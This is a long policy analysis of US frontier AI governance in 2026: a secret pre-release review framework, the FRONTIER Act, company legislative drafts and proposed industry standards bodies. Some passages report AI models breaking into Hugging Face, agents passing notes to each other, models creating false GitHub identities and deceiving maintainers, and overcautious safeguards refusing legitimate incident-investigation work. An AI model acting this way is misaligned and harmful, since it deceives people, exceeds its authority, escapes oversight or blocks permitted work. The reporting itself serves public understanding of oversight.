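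The events of July 2026 show how much a reviewer can miss. OpenAI's models began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale and the day after officials reportedly cleared it. Nolan cites an account in which OpenAI's researchers trace the behaviour to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model started leaving notes for one another. OpenAI evidently did not understand what was happening during the weeks the government spent examining GPT-5.6, so it could not have warned anyone.

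The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it would be unfair to say the reviewers missed something obvious. But a review that begins when a developer is ready to sell is poorly suited to detecting models that the developer keeps for itself. The order's voluntary design also leaves other gaps, for which the Congressional Research Service mentions three possible causes: developers that decline to take part, criteria that are too narrow and reviews that are too short.

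The British government's AI Security Institute tested released models that July. In tests where the models had internet access and some safety filters were turned off, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These included inventing false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceiving people who maintained software there. US officials had already reviewed both models but may not have known about this behaviour. Nobody outside the government knows whether the American tests cover it. Protect Democracy argues that independent evaluators need to know, because otherwise they may duplicate the government's work or contradict it.

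| Model | Does the reported framework cover it? | What officials would get before release |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, at the frontier | Yes, if the developer volunteers | A nearly final version, for up to 30 days |
| Closed, some way behind the frontier | Probably not | Nothing |
| Closed, for the developer's internal use only | Unclear, since the review is tied to release | Probably nothing |
| Open-weight, American | No | Nothing |
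| Open-weight, Chinese | No | Nothing |

### Why critics call it a licence

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that its voluntary testing programme would really be compulsory prior approval. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. The administration had taken Fable off the market and was now restricting GPT-5.6. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. The officials did not seem to know which safety standards would make them comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

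Ball joined OpenAI in July, and his employer has an interest in how officials treat its models. But he made these arguments before the move, and people with different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner, of the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, reached the same conclusion in August.

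Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licence. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, OpenAI agreed to its restriction, and the framework is voluntary. The argument depends on what developers learn from the sequence. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, it knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It could reasonably suspect that they would use export controls if it refused, which made the request hard to treat as optional.

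OpenAI's case is much closer to a de facto licence than Anthropic's. Anthropic obeyed a binding order under export law, a harsh but familiar kind of measure, after its model was already on sale. OpenAI was ready to launch and no order prevented it, but it waited until officials were satisfied. The public evidence for a system of permissions therefore consists mainly of OpenAI's 13-day wait. Developers may have waited many times since August without announcing it, but outsiders cannot check this under the framework.

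The administration's answer starts with the text of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which denies any licensing requirement. In its opening lines, Trump also refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". On this view, the framework formalises what careful companies were already doing. Anthropic had let government testers examine Mythos Preview before anyone required it.

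The administration can also point to real dangers, including the hacking skills of Mythos Preview. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. If the government had waited for Congress to act, several more generations of models would have gone on sale first. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

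Conner objects to giving one president this power without limits. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding up its competitor. He finds such cases easy to imagine because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". However, the government also restricted OpenAI and released Anthropic's models within three weeks, which is some evidence against his concern.

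Both sides have a point, but the word "voluntary" matters less than it seems to. A statutory licence comes with deadlines, reasons for refusal and usually an appeal. The senators asked the administration which of these an affected company would have, including whether it could submit technical evidence and ask officials to reconsider. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release, and how they would ensure that developers of similar models were treated alike. Under a framework that is officially not a licence, a developer may get none of these protections, and some might lack the resources Anthropic had to negotiate for 18 days.

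### Who was briefed

The journalists who covered the meeting of 4 August agree that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, but they disagree somewhat about who else did. Forlini's sources mentioned a variety of smaller companies, while a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported a month later that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. A few smaller companies may have attended without being typical of the rest.

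Even the leading laboratories had not seen the details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Two people familiar with the meeting said that some participants felt they had received little guidance, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Others thought this was natural because the framework would change as the technology did.

This weakens one version of the complaint about unequal knowledge. If the framework leaves its main terms undefined, Google can't learn exactly where the line is by reading it. The large companies' advantage comes more from experience. OpenAI and Anthropic have each negotiated the release of a particular model, so they know which officials objected, what they tested and which changes satisfied them. Rogers inferred a similar advantage for experienced makers of medical devices, but here nobody else can look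 up the rules.

Suppose a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue trains a closed model that might be state-of-the-art. It has not seen the framework, so it doesn't know whether its model is covered. It could ask, and perhaps wait 30 days for a review it did not need, or it could launch without asking. If officials then shut the model down for 18 days, as they did with Fable, the start-up would lose about $2.5 million. It might survive that loss, but it would have no idea how long the shutdown would last.

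Some companies may not opt in to a review they know too little about, a worry reported in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. If they stayed out, secrecy would mean that the government saw less, as well as making the review less fair, and the missing companies would be the ones it already knew least about.

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they accept that officials may need to withhold some parts, but warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. The signers range from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left. They are mostly advocacy groups and think tanks,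 so the letter is better evidence of support across the political spectrum than of small laboratories' experience. It gives no example of a developer that lost business because of the framework, though such an example would have been surprising only one month after the briefing.

Officials justified the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document was changing. National security is a good reason to hide the tests, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is a much weaker reason to hide how a company applies, how long a review can take or who decides. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, drew the same distinction in Mitchell's article. China also keeps its testing methods largely secret, but a Chinese start-up can at least read the national standard.

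### What a month costs the leader

Ball has also argued that a delay uses up the most profitable months of a model's life. If he is right, the review mainly burdens the incumbents, the opposite of what the 28 organisations fear.

Suppose a hypothetical leading model earns $500 million a month for the six months before rivals match it, then $200 million a month for another six months until its developer replaces it, for a total of $4.2 billion. If a review takes the first 30 days and the rivals keep working, the developer loses a month at the top rate, or 12 per cent of the total. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have cost about 6 per cent, and the 90 days in the May draft would have cost 36 per cent.

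If rivals also have to wait, the leader instead loses the last month of the model's life, when the model earns $200 million, or about 5 per cent. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether the review covers every close rival. The reported framework doesn't, because it excludes all open-weight models and seems likely to exclude closed models that are slightly less advanced.

Ball's argument therefore holds for the direct burden of review. A company just behind the frontier gains up to a month on the leader without doing anything. In June the delays also affected the leaders unequally. Anthropic's newest models were off the market for two weeks while OpenAI faced no public restriction, and then OpenAI had to wait as well.

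However, the figures probably overstate what an incumbent loses, because some customers who wanted the new model will wait two weeks for it. During the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI could still work with its chosen partners. Anthropic voluntarily kept Mythos Preview from the public, which suggests that a developer may value its reputation, or its relations with the government, more than a few months of sales.

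A review that burdens incumbents today could still give them an advantage later. The follower that gains a month is not yet at the frontier. When it gets there, it falls under the review, with no experience of the process and perhaps only one product. The framework therefore helps companies catch up but may then make it harder for them to overtake. A developer thinking of raising money to challenge OpenAI would care about both effects, though the second is harder to quantify.

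### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

The framework's exclusion of open-weight models affects competition more than any other part of it. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption may not be permanent, since officials told the industry they were considering whether to add open models later, according to Mitchell.

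The government reviews closed models before release but not models with downloadable weights, which is an odd choice from a security standpoint. When Commerce objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could turn it off in an afternoon, but nobody can turn off a model once its weights have been downloaded.

A reasonable defence is that open-weight models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones. If reviewers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, companies have those months to repair their software before a free model has the same ability. This defence weakens as the gap narrows. Nolan describes the open-weight releases of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, as landing "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier.

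Adding open models to the framework would not solve this, because a voluntary American review can't make Moonshot submit Kimi K3. Officials could test it only once everyone else could download it. The developers who waited for review would be American, and their customers could use a Chinese model for that month and might not come back.

This probably explains the exemption better than any belief that open models are safe. The exemption also suits Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models and is a leading American developer of them. Nvidia's staff attended the briefing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary the week before. None of this shows that Nvidia wrote the exemption. But Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, was best placed to argue for open models, and the small laboratories that build them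 were mostly absent.

Some small laboratories told Fortune's Nolan that the exemption could push customers towards closed models which the government had approved. Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could volunteer for a review and what would follow if they did. The push towards approved models is probably weak so far, because the review is secret and produces no public certificate that a customer such as a bank could ask to see. That push would become a serious problem if developers started to advertise that their models had passed.

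Chinese models also limit how far the review can entrench anyone, because customers can switch to them. The senators fear that the government will drive customers to do so. They point out in their letter that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the controls of 12 June. But share prices move for many reasons, and this laboratory was already under American trade restrictions. Their other example is more persuasive. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, because safeguards made American models refuse much of the work.

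A customer who has seen Fable disappear in an afternoon has a practical reason to keep a copy of an open model such as Kimi K3, which no official can switch off. The government then has less influence over what the customer uses and gets no information about it from a developer. Open models therefore protect entrants and customers but reduce what the government can see, and so far the framework has done nothing to change that.

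### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also asked who was taking part and which law authorised the programme. On 1 September it sued four agencies to get a faster answer. It argued that information about the review would be out of date within weeks, because officials could again make decisions that nobody could check each time a new model appeared.

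By 15 September the White House science office had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Conner noted on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished, two weeks after leading companies signed the White House Accord, a separate set of voluntary commitments.

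On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited several grounds for withholding it, including the exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, unless somebody classified it afterwards. As of early November 2026 the White House had not published the framework, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether it must.

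When asked for the programme's legal basis, the government pointed to a draft of an executive order from 24 May, which it withheld. The other 28 records on the list of withheld documents are messages to AI laboratories, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. They run from 25 June to 17 September, about one every three days, so officials were still deciding who could have early access long after the disputes over Fable and GPT-5.6 had ended.

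The government says it chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. Officials therefore learn who the leading developers' customers are, which none of the 2023 licensing proposals called for. The use of these lists also suggests that a company becomes a trusted partner by buying from one of those developers. A bank that already does so can get a new model early and repair its systems before criminals have anything similar. A competitor that uses an open-weight model probably can't, and neither can the volunteers who maintain much of the free software that both banks run on, unless a developer counts them as customers.

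## The FRONTIER Act and the developers' own drafts of a federal law

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Commerce Department an explicit power to suspend a dangerous model. The department had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models three weeks earlier. Obernolte and Trahan developed the bill as part of a broader plan, the Great American AI Act, which they had released as a draft in June. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own outlines of a federal law that same month, so legislators could compare the bill with what two of the companies it would regulate had asked for.

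In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier before.

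| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; file a disclosure statement; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
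| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the past 36 months | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

The disclosure statement would list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models or planned training runs. Biden's reporting rule would have given officials some notice of a large training run. Under this bill, they might first learn of a new model from a quarterly summary of internal use.

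Officials could learn much more from the verifiers of very large developers. A verifier would have access to the company's staff, records and systems, including those for models in internal use. At least twice a year, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. If a new capability overturned one of its earlier findings, it would have seven days to report the change. If a verifier had reached that conclusion about Mythos Preview on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model widely, officials would have known by 3 March, five weeks before the announcement.

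This part of the law would take effect slowly. The department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers. Very large developers would then get a further year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If no suitable verifier applied, the duty would never take effect.

The bill also fills a gap in California's law that the break-in at Hugging Face exposed. Under the bill, loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of understanding what had happened, if a model involved had been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

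### A standard without a penalty

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the advocacy group behind the September letter about the secret framework. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The FRONTIER Act does define adequate safety. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, weighing each by its likelihood and size. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

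This standard could favour larger developers. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. One belongs to a developer with hundreds of millions of users and is expected to bring benefits of $20 billion. The other belongs to a newer rival and is expected to bring $500 million. Only the first model meets the standard, although both are equally dangerous. Verifiers would apply the standard only to very large developers, so the rival would be a company that had just joined the top tier, not a start-up.

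A bad assessment would have few direct consequences. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them. The bill sets fines for denying access or failing to file reports, but none for falling short of the standard. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment, which would create some public pressure. Officials could also write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which large developers would have to follow.

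The verifier would have mixed incentives. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, but its client would choose it and presumably pay it.

### Why the bill is not a licence

A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement amounts to registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement. It applies to companies, not to each model. The bill creates licences only for verifiers.

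The Commerce Secretary could still suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect before the department had finished its technical assessment. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

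The FRONTIER Act is a registration and disclosure law with an emergency power to impose bans. Developers need no permission to release a model, and officials have to justify each ban and keep justifying it. Hadfield's off-switch would instead have worked by suspending a registration that every covered model needed.

The procedure is far better than what Anthropic got in June. A company would receive a written explanation and a list of what it must do to end the suspension. It could request a hearing, which the department would have to decide within 30 days. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The department settled its dispute with Anthropic in 18 days, so a similar dispute under the bill might also end in private negotiation before anyone ruled on it.

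The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause might not prevent another surprise order under the export laws, because it depends on the government's stated reason. In June the department cited only a national security concern, and if it did so again, it could argue that the clause did not apply.

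### What the two companies proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, would give the central role to government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later, along with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amodei's essay |
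|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with more duties as revenue and spending grow | No figure; "the most capable" models | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | A compute threshold, no figure |
| What the government learns | Incidents within 72 hours, summaries of internal use, verifiers' reports | Results of its own tests, incidents, measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research | Incidents within 15 days, yearly certificates of compliance, risk reports every six months | Test results and prompt incident reports |
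| Outside evaluators | Auditors for large developers, licensed verifiers for the largest | Yearly auditors and CAISI-certified assessors | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review | A government agency or authorised private testers |
| Power to refuse | Emergency orders only | None | A menu of options, up to restricting models already released | Government can block or reverse a release |
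| State laws | Barred from regulating the same subjects | Overridden on the same risks | Kept unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | Not covered |

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could take a developer's licence away. The 2026 draft from his company, OpenAI, gives CAISI no power "to approve or block deployments". Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before release, publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release the model. OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper, and that developers should remain responsible for their own releases.

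*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through OpenAI's draft clause by clause. Khan describes the evaluation as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Her main objection is that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline, so the rule would bind developers least when the testers were busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a short extension instead. Still, unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would give officials a model to test for themselves before every major release.

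In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to be able to keep an unsafe model off the market, a power that OpenAI's draft leaves out. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have required useless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws. He thinks Mythos Preview has since made clear what the dangers are, and he now favours a system like the FAA's. This is close to approval regulation, though he would limit it to cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three.

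Anthropic's framework is more cautious than the essay. It lists possible ways to block or deter a release and leaves the choice to legislators. An agency might impose remedies itself or have to ask a court for them. Under one option, it could act only on a listed violation, such as a missing report, or on a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator, and not on its own judgment of the danger. That would guard against political favouritism, but it would give a private evaluator much of the power to block a release. Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

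### Whom the clauses burden

OpenAI's rejection of a veto helps OpenAI most, because a delay hurts the leading developer more than anyone else. Under OpenAI's draft, no delay could run past the deadline Congress set. Rivals that also needed an evaluation would benefit from this limit too.

OpenAI proposes basing the federal law on the California, New York and Illinois laws. That would also require little new work from OpenAI. CSIS found that the state proposals that passed were the ones that mirrored existing industry practice. A newcomer would have to create the safety frameworks and reporting systems that OpenAI already has.

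Two other clauses could directly disadvantage OpenAI's rivals. One would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and Khan warns that this might leave the government buying from a short list of incumbents. The other would give legal certainty to developers that share safety information, which she reads as a request for protection from antitrust law. She accepts the case for sharing warnings of attacks but fears that companies could use the same channel to agree on when to release models.

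Anthropic's draft burdens the company itself more. A power to block releases would apply to Anthropic's own models first. The company had an example of this two days after publishing the draft, when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict Fable 5. But Anthropic might also expect to pass tests that a less careful rival would fail, which would leave it with less competition.

The reporting duties Anthropic proposes would probably burden its rivals more than Anthropic, whose voluntary safety policy already provides for risk reports. Its proposed compute threshold is lower than the FRONTIER Act's and would bring in rich companies some way behind the frontier. It would cover models like Meta's Llama 3.1, which the FRONTIER Act would miss. Anthropic also wants a channel for covered developers to warn the government and one another when someone distils their models without permission. This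 would mostly hurt developers that catch up cheaply by copying.

Neither company's definition of a reportable incident covers what happened that July. OpenAI's draft covers incidents "involving deployed models", which would exclude incidents caused only by unreleased models. Anthropic's covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Both companies wrote their definitions before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so there is no reason to think they had it in mind. OpenAI has since asked California for closer monitoring during training and evaluation. But the two drafts show how easily a developer can write a definition that exempts it from reporting its own most serious incidents.

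*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies and found that Meta rejects all review before release. Meta offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would see a model earlier than under any of the other proposals, but could not stop it. Pielemeier and colleagues also note objections from competitors outside the five, including the smaller developer Cohere.

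### The dispute over state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The White House has pursued it since an executive order in December 2025. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative plan and called on Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Supporters of pre-emption want to spare companies from having to follow differing state rules.

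The three state laws on frontier developers are largely alike, so the patchwork of rules these developers face is still fairly small. The laws' heaviest duties apply only to companies with high revenue, so those companies would save the most if Congress replaced the state laws. A start-up training smaller models has almost no duties under these laws yet, but it would no longer have to worry about what another state might require next year.

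The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would leave the country worse off. The FRONTIER Act would override less state law. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, but they could not impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill sets no end date for this restriction.

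The bill also sets no start date, so pre-emption would presumably apply as soon as the president signed it, while large developers would have a year before they had to publish frameworks under the federal law. Khan identified the same danger in OpenAI's draft, under which Congress could pre-empt working state laws years before CAISI was able to replace them. States may be able to avoid this under the bill, because it bars them from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations. California could argue that its law, in force since January 2026, isn't new, but a court would have to decide.

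In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and assessments, and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. If enough opted in, more officials would see reports about frontier models than do now.

Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if it passes a regime at least as strong as the one in Anthropic's framework, and only where federal and state law directly overlap. ARI's condition is almost the same and shares several identical phrases. Amodei's essay thanks Brad Carson, ARI's president, for comments on a draft. The two organisations should not count as independent sources of support for the position, though that doesn't make it wrong.

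Anthropic's proposal fits some of ARI's other conditions less well. ARI wants government evaluators at first, because private ones hardly exist, whereas Anthropic would begin with private evaluators and build up government capacity over time. Khan also favors using officials, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. Like Anthropic's proposal, the FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. ARI gives its overall view of the bill in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

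### Just below and just above the line

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just under the bill's first threshold. It would have no obligations to the federal government, however capable the model turned out to be. States could not make it report security incidents either, because the bill pre-empts such requirements for every AI model. The developer would also lack the bill's protection against arbitrary orders, which applies only to frontier models. Officials can raise the threshold but not lower it, so more efficient training would let increasingly capable models stay below it.

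At 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents, both of which are cheap. But it could also receive an emergency order. If the developer earned $50 million a year, all from that model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $6 million.

The next threshold depends on spending. The entrant in the earlier illustration earned $50 million a year and had raised $2 billion. If it spends $330 million a year on AI development, or $990 million over 36 months, it has only the basic duties. At $340 million a year, or $1.02 billion over 36 months, it also needs a framework, an auditor and quarterly summaries. If these cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, they would add about 0.6 per cent to its spending, which is unlikely to stop it. A fine of up to $1 million a day is a greater threat, since each day at the maximum would cost it 2 per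 cent of a year's revenue.

A laboratory that sells nothing would never reach this threshold, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. The 36-month window also lets fast-growing companies stay below the top tier for a while. A developer with revenue of $0.3 billion, $0.9 billion and $3.6 billion in successive years, a total of $4.8 billion, would not need a verifier, even though it might already have one of the best models in the world.

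Anthropic's draft would exempt the $340 million entrant from every duty, even if it trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Once its research spending passed $1 billion a year, it would take on all the duties at once, including outside evaluation, and might also risk a ban. A rich laboratory with no sales would have only the basic duties under the bill, but the full set under Anthropic's draft.

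OpenAI's draft has no figures, so a start-up could not tell whether it was in the frontier tier. Khan calls the audits and evaluations a potential "tollbooth" for companies entering that tier, and notes that the draft does not specify who would pay for them. The deadline for CAISI's evaluation would help a start-up that could not wait long, because it could launch its model if CAISI missed the deadline. But it could not sell the model to federal agencies until CAISI had evaluated it.

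## The White House Accord and the proposed industry standards body

While Congress considered the FRONTIER Act, three of the companies it would regulate were planning their own standards body, and six signed safety commitments with President Trump. The idea of a standards body gained support after Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. It called for an American organisation to test the most advanced models.

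His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for insider trading, licenses securities professionals and is funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

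### A watchdog that its members pay for

Under Hassabis's plan, the leading developers would pay for the body and would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Its staff would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

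The voluntary stage is much like the government's unpublished review framework, including the 30 days. The compulsory stage would be approval regulation with a private examiner, so developers would in effect need a licence. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, calls the plan politically astute, because the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected licensing but might accept a plan that began as voluntary.

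Hassabis wanted the rules to cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. The body would identify frontier models by their scores on benchmarks that it kept updating. This would cover a capable model that was trained cheaply, such as DeepSeek's V3 when it was released, but only after training. A Chinese developer would have little reason to volunteer for testing. If the tests became compulsory, the law could keep its model out of American products more easily than it could stop people from downloading the weights.

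The proposal drew support from some people who usually disagree. Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of anything resembling licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

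FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. According to the consultancy SLCG, FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to label risky ones that way, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG has a stake in the matter because it advises firms that litigate for or against brokers, but Kahn also cites whistleblowers who accused FINRA of going easy on brokers at the biggest firms.

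An AI body would have far fewer members than FINRA, which makes fees awkward to set. Suppose it costs $60 million a year and has six members: five incumbents with revenue of $50 billion each and the entrant from the earlier illustration, with $50 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $10 million, a fifth of the entrant's revenue. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the entrant pays about $12,000. That is much fairer to the entrant, but the body then gets nearly all its money from the incumbents, the companies it most needs to be able to refuse.

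Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated were paying them. FINRA tries to protect itself by having more public than industry governors, but public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues would have only neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested". The industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations.

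They also want each developer to commit money and access to its models together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. At present, each company chooses what access to grant, one release at a time. The commitment would improve visibility more than anything in Hassabis's timetable, because a review beginning 30 days before release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

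A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a rating for each model, giving the detailed findings to its developer in confidence, and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. A start-up would then see a rival's rating but would not learn which failures to look for in its own model.

### Four plans for a standards body

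Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the SEC would oversee the new body. Kahn notes that no federal agency except the SEC has explicit legal authority to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations. The SEC's authority was written for the securities industry, so Bessent's plan would probably need a new law. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the administration has not announced such a body.

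Google has published a plan for a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. As Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, a developer would itself certify a significantly more capable model to FARO before releasing it. Auditors would initially check whether the company had followed its own stated process. This is much weaker than Hassabis's plan, in which someone other than the developer would test the model and could eventually fail it.

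The plan closest to being carried out involves the government least. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's intended name and reports that it too would be modeled on FINRA.

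| Plan | Who would supervise the body | Could it refuse a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's essay | The US government | Not at first; later a model would have to pass to enter the US market | Proposal of July 2026 |
| Treasury plan | The SEC | Not reported | Under White House review in July, according to unnamed sources |
| Google's FARO | The US government | No discretionary power to block | Company proposal |
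| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Nobody in government | It would have no legal power to | Planned for launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 |

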